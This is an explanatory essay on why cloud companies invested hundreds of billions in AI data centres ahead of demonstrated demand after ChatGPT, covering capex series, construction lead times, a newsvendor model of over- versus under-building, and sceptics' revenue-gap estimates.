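# Why cloud companies built AI data centres ahead of demand after ChatGPT, and how the bet has been judged

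## What was built, by whom and when

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next two years or slightly more, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and later Oracle committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), before most of the demand for them existed. The usual measure of such spending is capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the five companies' combined capex at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026.

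Some people who study the bet think it prudent, because a company that runs short of computing capacity loses customers to rivals that have it. Others think the spending outran any revenue that could plausibly follow. A third view is that each company was right to join the race, although together they built too much. A fourth is that the public may end up with cheap and useful computing while the investors who paid for it lose money. All four views depend on how data centres get built, especially how early a company has to order one.

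### What a hyperscaler sells

Hyperscalers are companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Most of them rent out computers. A bank or a software firm that needs servers can buy and house its own, or it can rent them from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These three services hold about 65% of the world cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). Small customers pay by the hour for each chip, with storage and network traffic charged separately. Large customers negotiate contracts, promising a minimum annual spend in return for dedicated capacity, support and security guarantees. Revenue that customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered is called backlog.

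Oracle runs a smaller cloud of the same kind. Meta is the exception because its data centres mainly serve its own products, such as Facebook and Instagram, so it earns its return from advertising rather than from renting out computing power.

Some of the biggest customers are AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and sell access to their models, either by subscription or by the amount of text a model processes. Neoclouds are newer companies than the hyperscalers and mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and hyperscalers are among the neoclouds' customers.

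### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre draws high-voltage electricity from the grid, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Switchgear distributes the power around the site, and batteries and diesel generators supply it during outages. The racks of servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers or liquid cooling remove. Network cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. The building itself is a plain shell on a large plot of land. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that servers take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre. Cooling takes about 7% in an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% in an inefficient one.

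An AI data centre differs from a conventional one in its chips. Conventional servers rely on central processing units, which are general-purpose chips. AI work needs accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Packing accelerators tightly makes the racks run hot and use a lot of power. According to IEA (2026), the agency's follow-up report, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

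AI data centres are also very expensive. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including its share of land, building, electrical equipment and cooling. About two-thirds of that is for the server rack itself. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the cost at about $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for a similar share, some $30 billion. (A gigawatt would supply about 750,000 American homes.) The IEA's range of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, is close to this, and is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of equal capacity.

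So most of the money goes into the part that ages fastest. Companies spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, the number of years they expect to use it. Alphabet uses six years for servers and network equipment, and seven to forty years for the data centres that house them. It is therefore useful to group capacity into vintages by the year it was bought and follow each vintage through its working life.

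The accelerators are used for training, which creates a model, and inference, which runs the model to answer users. The IEA estimates that training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, took 25,000 GPUs about 14 weeks, and that the GPUs and their supporting equipment had a rated power of about 22 megawatts. By early 2025, the largest training run in the data the IEA used needed about 154 megawatts. A lab pays for training before anyone has paid to use the model, whereas inference grows with use. Each question requires new computation, and larger models and longer answers require more. The "reasoning" models that appeared in late 2024, which work through many intermediate steps before replying, require far more.

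Training and inference are easier to distinguish in company accounts than by the hardware they use. Both run on much the same high-specification servers, though some inference can use cheaper chips, so a company can often use hardware built for one to do the other. Their locations differ somewhat because a training cluster does not have to respond quickly to users. It can be built wherever land and power are available, well away from the cities where older data centres are concentrated.

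### Lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how the lead time for AI, the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, grew with scale. In the 2010s, a lab could rent the capacity it needed. By the 2020s, it had to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, which took time to negotiate and deliver, and expanding further required new sites and chip factories.

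Power shortages were already delaying data centres in the first year after ChatGPT. American data centres took one to three years to build between 2015 and 2020, according to the property company CBRE. Its *High Demand, Power Availability Delays Lead to Record Data Center Construction* (2023) reported that by September 2023 the shortage of power was adding two to four years, and in some cases six. The IEA still thought in 2025 that a data centre could be running in two to three years, but said that the energy system around it moves more slowly. Companies typically ask utilities to supply power within two years, Fortune (2026) reported, while the American power projects that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years to get from a grid request to operation.

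Builders also had to wait for equipment. Fortune (2024) put the wait for transformers at up to four years, the IEA follow-up at an average of two to three years, and McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* at up to 50 weeks in North America. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different kinds of transformer, since a substation unit is much bigger than one that serves a single hall. Chillers and generators were also in short supply in late 2023, according to Data Center Frontier's *4 Immediate Takeaways from CBRE's North America Data Center Trends H2 2023*.

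| Part | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, from first works to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection | as long as 5 to 10 years in many places (2026) | IEA |
| New or upgraded transmission line | adds 1 to 4 years (2023) | CBRE |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years (2026) | IEA |
| Backup diesel generators | up to 90 weeks (2023) | CBRE |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | up to 80 weeks in North America | McKinsey |
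| New chip factory | about 2 years (2026) | IEA |

These waits overlap, so the longest one determines when a data centre is ready. According to Amazon's summary of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders, AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and network gear between six and 24 months before it can bill a customer, depending on the component.

Most of the long waits are for land, a grid connection and a substation, which have to come first and take years but account for perhaps a third of the project's cost. A company can hold a powered site and decide later how many accelerators to install, as long as it can get them when it wants them, which in 2023 it often could not.

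### Building ahead of demonstrated demand

A company that needs capacity in 2026 may have to commit to it in 2023 or 2024, when it can see only that year's customers. Demonstrated demand, at a given date, is the capacity that customers are already paying for or have signed contracts to pay for. A company builds ahead of demonstrated demand when it commits money to more capacity than that.

Whether a company built ahead of demand depends on the demand when it signed the order or lease, which may be a year or two before it pays. Forecasts do not count as demonstrated demand, even if they turn out to be accurate, and neither does the popularity of a free product. A queue of customers proves that today's capacity is too small, but not how much of the capacity arriving in two years will sell. For Meta, which has few outside customers to sign contracts, demonstrated demand is the computing that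 its existing products already use and earn enough to pay for.

Jassy's letter, though from a later date, gives an example. He wrote that Amazon would earn revenue from much of its 2026 AWS spending only in 2027 and 2028, and that it already had customer commitments for a substantial portion of that spending. The portion under contract meets demonstrated demand, and the rest is ahead of demand. A contract counts as demand here even if the supplier helped finance the customer, as happened with some of the largest contracts. How far to discount such contracts is a separate question. "Ahead of demand" is not meant as a criticism, since any industry with long lead times, such as electricity, builds ahead of its customers to some degree.

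### From November 2022 to early 2025

Microsoft moved first, having backed OpenAI since 2019. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a further investment over several years, which the press put at $10 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues put Microsoft's total investment between 2019 and 2023 at over $13 billion, in exchange for a claim on roughly 49% of the future profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into Azure and its office software, and OpenAI rented its computing from Azure, so Microsoft was both its investor and its supplier. Later in 2023, Amazon and Google each agreed to invest in Anthropic, which also rents computing from both.

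Chips then ran short. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators the industry uses, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the coming quarter, about 50% more than analysts had expected. In July Microsoft's annual report listed GPUs among the supplies its data centres depended on. In September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the bottleneck was in advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and that he expected it to last about 18 months. CoreWeave and other neoclouds prospered during the shortage largely because they had chips to rent.

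Data-centre construction was already at a record when the AI build-out began. CBRE counted 2,288 megawatts of capacity under construction in the main American markets in the first half of 2023, 25% more than a year before. In Northern Virginia, the largest market in the world, capacity under construction had risen from 284 megawatts in late 2020 to 918. Given the lead times, developers must have planned much of this for ordinary cloud computing before ChatGPT existed. The AI build-out competed with these projects for the same substations.

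In 2024 the companies began to forecast higher capital expenditure (capex) in the guidance they update each quarter. Meta started the year with a forecast of $30 billion to $37 billion, raised it to $35 billion to $40 billion in April, and raised the bottom of the range twice more that year. Alphabet spent $12 billion in the first quarter and told investors to expect about that much or more in each of the next three. Microsoft said in July that it would spend more in its coming fiscal year than in the one just finished, and in October Amazon forecast about $75 billion for 2024 and more in 2025.

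In early January 2025 Microsoft said it was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in the fiscal year to June. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to need much less computing than its American rivals, and a week later the leading designers of AI chips had lost around 20% of their market value, according to the IEA. On 21 January OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate at the White House. The venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, the first $100 billion of it immediately, beginning at Abilene in Texas. The name had circulated in 2024 for a different scheme, which Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* describes. That scheme was a single Microsoft and OpenAI facility of one to five gigawatts that was supposed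 to open in 2028.

The hyperscalers did not cut back after chip shares fell. Within weeks, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon forecast over $100 billion. Together with Microsoft and Meta, they planned to spend as much as $300 billion on AI that year, which the IEA noted was over 20% more than the entire US power sector invests annually.

### The spending series

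Wachter and Wachter compiled the following figures from company filings, for use in a model of what the investment implies about future productivity. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
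| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Total as share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Total spending slipped from $155 billion to $150 billion in the year after ChatGPT, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. In that first year, Amazon's spending fell by $11 billion while it was cutting back the warehouse building of the pandemic years, and Microsoft and Oracle each spent about $4 billion more. Decisions made in 2023 would in any case show up mostly in the figures for later years, because companies pay after they commit to spending and chips were hard to get.

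Wachter and Wachter note for comparison that the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The five companies' capex also grew from 3.3% of American private fixed investment in 2022 to a projected 13.7% in 2026. Measuring their worldwide spending against American totals, however, overstates the weight of the build-out in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

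Another weakness is that the series covers everything the companies bought, including Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, and no company publishes a figure for AI alone. Even in the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in spending. AI's share of the 2022 total is unknown, so growth in the total since then is a poor guide to growth in AI spending, which was very likely faster.

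The companies' years also cover different months. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and the table lists each under the calendar year in which it ends. Microsoft's "2023" therefore began in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and its first full fiscal year after the release was 2024.

Leases are the most awkward problem in comparing these figures. A company can buy a data centre or sign a finance lease, a long lease that works much like a purchase on credit. Meta's capex figures from 2023 on include repayments on such leases, while those of Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle do not. Wachter and Wachter write that Microsoft's figures include them, but that is doubtful. Microsoft's figure for fiscal 2025 is $64.6 billion, well short of the about $80 billion it had said it was on track to invest in AI data centres alone. The gap is roughly what one would expect if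 the leases are counted elsewhere. Such choices change the totals a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) relays a Financial Times count of $410 billion for four companies in 2025, more than the $381 billion in the table for five.

The five companies' capex figures leave out some capacity. When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud, the payment counts as a running cost rather than capex. Oracle's figure also excludes GPUs that its customers pay for in advance or supply themselves. Outside the five, Elon Musk's company xAI and four neoclouds spent about another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Capex also lags behind what companies have committed to spend. Microsoft's signed leases on property not yet in use rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

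The forecast for 2026 has risen since Wachter and Wachter published in June. The technology writer Charles Fitzgerald tallies company guidance on capital spending each quarter. At the end of October, his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) listed Amazon at $220 billion for the year, Alphabet at $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at $135 billion to $145 billion. The total for these four companies, which excludes Oracle, is $720 billion to $740 billion, up from $690 billion in the table above. They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, citing late delivery of capacity from outside suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

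## The builders' case: too little capacity costs more than too much

The executives who approved this spending defended it mostly on quarterly earnings calls, where analysts question a company's management. By the summer of 2024, many of the questions were about overbuilding. Executives usually answered that having too little capacity would be a more expensive mistake than having too much.

### What the executives argued

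On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held on 23 July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler suggested that the hyperscalers had been short of capacity a year earlier, were now roughly meeting demand and might be overbuilt by 2025. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". If Alphabet did build too much, he said, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it elsewhere, whereas failing to invest at the front of the field would have much worse consequences. Pichai was speaking only for Alphabet, which had Search, YouTube and a cloud business to absorb spare machines. He did not say that the industry as a whole could not overbuild.

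Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument eight days later, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024). He said that training Llama 4, Meta's next model, would probably take almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3, and that it was hard to predict what later models would need. Because new sites had long lead times, he said, "I'd rather risk building capacity before it is needed, rather than too late". Zuckerberg expected it to take years before products such as Meta's AI assistant made money themselves, and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, expected no meaningful revenue from generative AI in 2024.

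Amazon's Andy Jassy gave the most balanced account of the risks of having too little or too much capacity (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). He said AWS has to keep the right quantities of thousands of items in about 110 locations. Most providers hold more than they need because customers' services fail or cannot grow when capacity runs short, but if a provider has too much, "the economics are pretty woeful". Jassy said that AWS had spent 18 years learning to forecast the right amount, and that customers who want a few hundred thousand AI chips give plenty of notice. At the time, AWS wanted more capacity than it had.

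In February 2025, Amazon's Andy Jassy defended a plan to spend over $100 billion that year by calling AI a "once-in-a-lifetime" kind of business opportunity, CIO Dive reported. On the same call, he admitted that AWS "could be growing faster" if it were not still short of chips and power, according to The Spokesman-Review. Microsoft had said much the same about its own cloud a week earlier.

Microsoft's executives had made a different argument on the company's earnings call of 30 July 2024. Chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft started "from the demand side" and bought computing equipment only when it saw demand. But chief financial officer Amy Hood said that roughly half of the year's capital spending had gone on land, buildings and leases that would earn money over 15 years and beyond. Microsoft had to rely on forecasts for those.

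All of these people were explaining to shareholders why they had committed the shareholders' money. Their statements are good evidence of how they reasoned but weaker evidence that they were right about the costs.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard model of this kind of choice. A newsvendor has to order papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. Running out loses sales, and unsold papers are waste. Call the cost of being one unit short Cu, and the cost of having one unit idle Co. Another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance that someone will need it, multiplied by Cu, is greater than the chance that nobody will, multiplied by Co. The two are equal where

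chance that capacity covers demand = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If both mistakes cost the same, the right amount to build is the median forecast, which demand is equally likely to land above or below. If a unit of missing capacity costs four times as much as a unit of idle capacity (Cu = 4, Co = 1), the ratio Cu/(Cu + Co) is 4/5, and the company should build to the 80th percentile of its forecast.

How much capacity that is depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose demand follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 units. On this lopsided curve, demand cannot fall below zero but may turn out several times larger than expected. If sigma, which measures the curve's spread, is 0.7, about two-thirds of outcomes lie between 50 and 200, and the 80th percentile is 100 × e^(0.7 × 0.84), or about 180. The company therefore builds 80% more than its median forecast, and some of the capacity stands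 idle in four cases out of five.

Averaged over all outcomes, a company that builds 180 units still loses less from building too much or too little than one that builds 100, about 156 compared with about 206. Idle capacity is therefore poor evidence that a builder miscalculated, because this policy leaves some capacity idle most of the time.

The four-to-one ratio is hard to justify from rental income alone, however, because accelerators are expensive to own. An idle unit loses the company the cost of owning it. A missing unit loses the income it would have earned, minus the cost of ownership and running costs such as electricity. The second loss is four times the first only if ownership takes a fifth of the income left after running costs. If ownership takes half, the two losses are equal and the company should build only to the median.

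The builders argue that a shortage costs them more than lost rent. A bank that cannot get capacity from AWS may move to Azure and stay there, and a company without a leading model may lose its place in search or office software. Such competition can make Cu very high. Its effect is the part of the calculation that nobody can look up in the accounts, and none of the executives gave a figure for it in their answers.

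Without such a figure, the argument sets no obvious limit on how much capacity to build. The table keeps Cu at 4 and uses the same forecast, changing only the cost of an idle unit.

| Cost of an idle unit (Co) | Build to this percentile | Units built (median forecast = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50th | 100 |
| 2 | 67th | 135 |
| 1 | 80th | 180 |
| 0.5 | 89th | 235 |
| 0.25 | 94th | 299 |
| 0.1 | 98th | 397 |

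The right amount to build grows without limit as Co approaches zero or as Cu rises. Pichai's comparison would have supported capex of $100 billion in 2024 as well as it supported the roughly $50 billion that Alphabet spent. The nearest thing to a limit was what the companies could afford, which was a lot. In mid-2024 Alphabet held $101 billion in cash and securities, and over the previous year its operations had brought in $60.8 billion more than it spent on capex. That was enough money for Alphabet to survive a mistake, but it would not have reduced the mistake's cost.

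### How cheap is an idle data centre?

Most of the executives' supporting claims are reasons to think that Co, the cost of excess capacity, is low. Pichai argued that a company can use surplus capacity for its own products. Microsoft had already made a similar argument in 2023, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said the company could not have produced so many AI products without a shared platform, because building for each separately would have cost too much. By July 2024, Hood was arguing that because outside developers and Microsoft's own applications ran on the same infrastructure, the company did not need to know in advance which of them would grow.

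Meta's case for reuse was more specific. Li said that servers built to train generative models could switch to inference, or could rank posts and advertisements once Meta added some general-purpose computing and storage. Ranking already made money for Meta, whose quarterly advertising revenue had risen 22% in a year to $38.3 billion, and Li attributed part of the growth to AI. Goldman (2024), in *Meta’s AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street*, cautioned investors that the advertising systems used older machine-learning methods, not generative AI. But this strengthens Meta's reuse argument, because the company had a profitable use for spare accelerators even if chatbots failed to catch on.

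Microsoft and Alphabet were more exposed. If businesses had lost interest in generative AI, demand for Microsoft's AI assistants would probably have weakened along with demand from Azure's AI customers, leaving fewer other uses for the spare capacity. Reuse also does not recover the full cost, because an accelerator that takes over work from a cheaper server saves only the price of that server.

A second reason to expect a low Co is that buildings outlast chips. In an alternative version of the model described below, Wachter and Wachter borrow another economist's estimates of about $13 billion per gigawatt for the building and its power supply, and $28 billion for the computing equipment. They assume that the building and power supply last twenty years and the equipment five. A one-gigawatt building with power but no chips then loses about $0.65 billion of its value each year, and one full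 of chips loses over $6 billion. Adding the 15% return that they assume investors require brings the yearly costs to $2.6 billion and $12.4 billion. Leaving out the chips therefore cuts the cost of an idle building by about four-fifths.

That matters if a company can put off buying the chips, as Nadella and Hood said Microsoft could. Nadella put the equipment at "60+%" of capital spending and said Microsoft left some buildings half-finished until it needed them. (Hood's figure was about half, but she was counting a particular year's spending, including leases, while Nadella may have meant the cost of a typical data centre.) Hood said Microsoft had long slowed its purchases of conventional processors when demand weakened, and would do the same with GPUs. Meta likewise kept its sites at different stages of construction so that it could expand quickly without committing much money to later years.

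The newsvendor rule then gives different answers for buildings and for chips. If an empty building costs only a fifth as much as a full one, and chips arrive the day the company orders them, the company in the example should have buildings and power ready for about 320 units but buy chips for only as many as customers ask for. Under those assumptions, building far ahead of demand looks quite cautious.

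In 2023 and 2024, however, buyers had to wait for chips. Hood said on the same call that Azure was short of AI capacity, would stay short for the rest of 2024, and had turned to outside providers because it had fallen behind. A company that waited for clear demand before ordering GPUs risked the kind of shortage that the builders considered too expensive. It could instead order chips early, and much of the money did go on equipment. Alphabet said that servers were the largest part of its $13 billion of capex in the second quarter of 2024, ahead of data centres. For that part of the spending, Co was low only if the chips could keep earning revenue for years.

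The builders' other defence is that demand is growing, so a company that seems to have built too much may only have built a little early. If the company in the example builds 180 units, finds that demand is 100, and sees it double every year, demand will reach 180 in about ten months.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate and the size of the first mistake. In the second quarter of 2024, the one these executives were reporting on, Azure and Google Cloud each grew 29% on the year before. At that rate the surplus would last about 28 months. Hood attributed eight percentage points of Azure's growth to AI, which was growing much faster than the rest but from a small base. Even if demand doubled every year, a company whose demand came in at the 20th percentile of its forecast, or about 55 units, would need 20 months to fill its capacity, which is over a third of a five-year life.

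Demand growth also absorbs a surplus only if the company stops adding to it. A company that applied the rule again a year later, with a median forecast of 200, would expand its capacity to 360. If demand always matched the median forecast, 44% of its capacity would be idle each time new capacity opened. The hyperscalers kept adding capacity, and their combined capex rose in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### What the spending implies about productivity

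Spending is evidence of what executives expect. Wachter and Wachter infer those expectations from the capex figures, a method economists call revealed preference. They ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become for the companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 to break even.

In their model the sector's output depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

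Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies invest until the yearly return on the last dollar just covers its depreciation plus the return investors require. The formula implies that the capital they want is proportional to z, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much capital. Wachter and Wachter do not need to know the required return to make this comparison, provided it stays the same throughout.

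Wachter and Wachter then estimate how much capital the companies had to begin with. They assume that the $155 billion of capital spending in 2022 was just enough to replace equipment that loses a quarter of its value every year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. This includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which is their own estimate because no company had given formal guidance for that year.

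Now suppose that productivity jumps by a factor x, and that the companies raise their capital by the same factor at once. In the first year they replace worn-out equipment and buy all the additional capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending is therefore

620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x) = 2,452

which gives x ≈ 2.7. The capital stock rises from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion. With their other assumptions, the sector's output goes from about $740 billion a year to about $2 trillion, which would add roughly 5% to American GDP. (One passage of the paper has $870 billion and $2.34 trillion instead, but the lower pair fits its other results.) With a smaller jump the spending would lose money.

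The model's timing is unrealistic, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. It puts about half of the spending in the first year, whereas actual capex started low and accelerated. The size of the required jump also depends on the inputs. If 2027 spending matched the 2026 forecast, the formula would give 2.4. If equipment and buildings together lost 15% of their value a year instead of 25%, it would give 2.2. The assumption about 2022 matters more. Not all of that year's $155 billion was for AI, and if only half was comparable to the later AI spending while the other half carried on unchanged, the required jump would be about 4.4.

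Wachter and Wachter also calculate the factor each company would need to justify its spending on its own: 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Amazon's figure is probably low because its warehouses inflate its starting point. Oracle started with very little and is betting the most relative to its size.

These factors describe a larger bet than the one executives were defending in 2024. Capex in 2024 and 2025 was $607 billion, a quarter of the four-year total. The formula gives a jump of about 1.4 for those two years alone. Most of the 2.7 comes from spending in 2026 and 2027, which the companies could decide on after seeing how the first data centres sold.

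Wachter and Wachter write that the model identifies the boom that managers believe has happened but does not establish that one has, which limits its support for the builders' case. Managers can all be wrong at once, as those at telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. Cloud companies may also be counting on market shares that add up to more than the whole market. The model could err in the other direction too, because cautious managers might spend less than their expectations justify. Wachter and Wachter found that by June 2026 the boom was visible in the investment data but not yet in the productivity data.

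The newsvendor rule suggests another reason to be careful with the 2.7 figure. The model assumes that companies know how productive the sector has become and buy capital to match, but companies that follow the builders' logic deliberately buy more than they expect to need. In the example, they buy 1.8 times the median forecast. If they had no such margin in 2022 and have one that large now, their spending is consistent with a median expectation of a 1.5-fold jump in productivity (2.7 divided by 1.8). Jassy's remark that most providers hold spare capacity suggests that they had some margin all along, which would put the figure between 1.5 and 2.7.

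## The sceptics' case: spending outran any revenue in sight

Sceptics began by asking how much the new capacity would have to earn, which the executives had left out when they weighed the risk of building too much against the risk of building too little. In 2023 and 2024, AI products brought in very little compared with the money going into data centres. The best-known estimates of the gap came from David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

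### Cahn's arithmetic

In *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), Cahn used Nvidia's sales to estimate how much revenue the businesses using its chips would need. Nvidia was on course to sell GPUs at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. Cahn assumed that every dollar spent on a GPU required about another dollar to run it in a data centre, which brought the cost to $100 billion. The businesses using the chips, such as a start-up with an AI product, also had to make money. If computing took half of their revenue, they would need $200 billion.

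Cahn compared this with the revenue that AI might be earning. OpenAI was making $1 billion a year, according to press reports, and Microsoft expected $10 billion from its AI products. Cahn assumed $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. These add up to $71 billion, which leaves a gap of $129 billion, or "$125B+" as Cahn put it. He called the figures "dummy assumptions" and thought them extremely generous. Only OpenAI's $1 billion had been reported as actual revenue.

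*AI's $600B Question*, Cahn's June 2024 update for Sequoia Capital, uses the same formula. By then OpenAI's revenue had reached $3.4 billion, but the few other start-ups Cahn had seen growing were still below $100 million. He kept his guesses for the large companies and added a few more to the list.

| Billions of dollars | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, yearly rate | 50 | 150 (implied) |
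| Doubled for the rest of the data centre | 100 | 300 |
| Doubled again for the customer's margin | 200 | 600 |
| AI revenue assumed, per year | 71 | about 100 (implied) |
| Gap | over 125 | 500 |

Both doublings are rough. In 2023 Cahn described the second dollar as energy, which greatly overstates the cost of energy. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of servers running non-stop uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, or $3 billion over five years, while Epoch AI puts the computing hardware at some $30 billion. In 2024 Cahn widened the category to include buildings and backup generators, and pointed out that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts. Epoch AI's total of $44 billion per gigawatt, plus the electricity, suggests multiplying by about 1.6 instead of two, which would reduce the $600 billion to $480 billion. The formula also understates the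 total by leaving out accelerators that Nvidia does not sell, such as Google's TPUs.

The second doubling is harder to interpret because it includes a healthy margin for the customer but none for the company that built the data centre. Cahn acknowledged in 2023 that a profit for the cloud company would raise the total. If the cloud company kept a third of what it charged, it would charge $150 billion for the original $100 billion of capacity, and its customers would need $300 billion in revenue. However, an AI lab that is willing to lose money can pay its cloud bill in full with much less revenue, for as long as investors support it. The sum also counts only revenue from selling AI, so it would leave out the money Meta earned in 2024 by using accelerators to rank advertisements.

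### Spreading the revenue over several years

A more serious problem is that Cahn subtracted a single year's revenue, $71 billion, from the $200 billion he described as the "lifetime revenue" that one year's chips had to generate. If $100 billion of capacity has to earn $200 billion over five years, it needs $40 billion a year. Cahn's generous guess would have covered that easily, but the revenue he could document would not. There was therefore a gap in 2023, but it was at most $40 billion a year for that year's chips.

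Other writers have since lost the distinction altogether. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, reports the $600 billion as annual revenue.

The revenue needed over five years looks manageable only if the companies build once. If they spend another $100 billion the next year, they need $80 billion a year from customers, and that amount keeps rising until the oldest capacity is retired. The table shows the revenue needed, in billions of dollars, if spending stays level and if it grows by 50% a year.

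| Year | Level spending | Revenue needed that year | Growing spending | Revenue needed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 225 | 190 |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 338 | 325 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 506 | 528 |

With level spending, the requirement reaches $200 billion in the fifth year and stays there. From then on, Cahn's method of doubling a single year's spending gives exactly the right answer. While spending grows, it gives too high a figure for the current year. If spending grows at a rate g, the revenue needed now, as a share of Cahn's figure, is

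(1/5) × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + 1/(1+g)³ + 1/(1+g)⁴]

This is 52% when spending grows by half each year and 39% when it doubles. The hyperscalers' capex grew by between 50% and 100% a year in 2024 and 2025, so Cahn's method gave a figure roughly twice the revenue they needed at the time.

But revenue eventually has to reach the higher figure. If the companies in the right-hand columns stopped raising their spending after the fifth year and held it at $506 billion, the revenue they need would still climb from $528 billion to $1,013 billion by the ninth year, as larger vintages replace smaller ones. While spending is growing rapidly, the revenue needed now looks modest because most of the cost falls in later years.

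*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) extends the series with estimates of $840 billion for June 2025 and $1.5 trillion for July 2026. In it, each figure is the lifetime revenue needed for one year of spending. The figures below, again in billions of dollars, treat each estimate as one vintage and spread it over five years.

| Estimate | Lifetime revenue for that year's spending | Yearly revenue needed for all vintages so far |
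|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 200 | 40 |
| June 2024 | 600 | 160 |
| June 2025 | 840 | 328 |
| July 2026 | 1,500 | 628 |

The lifetime figures add up to about $3.1 trillion, close to Cahn's total of $3 trillion. The total is probably a little high, because he uses Nvidia's sales rate at the end of each year instead of its sales over the year. In mid-2026 Anthropic was selling at a rate of $47 billion a year and OpenAI apparently at over $30 billion, according to Evans (2026), a technology newsletter. Together these are about an eighth of the required $628 billion, or nearly a quarter of the requirement without the 2026 vintage, much of which was not yet running. The two labs are not the whole market, but the sceptics had found a real and growing gap even by the gentler method.

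Cahn also suggests checking his estimates by doubling the hyperscalers' yearly spending on data centres. Doubling the five companies' total capex gives $452 billion for 2024, $762 billion for 2025 and $1,510 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure matches Cahn's almost exactly, but the 2024 figure is a quarter below his $600 billion. His 2024 estimate looks too high, particularly as the capex total includes Amazon's warehouses.

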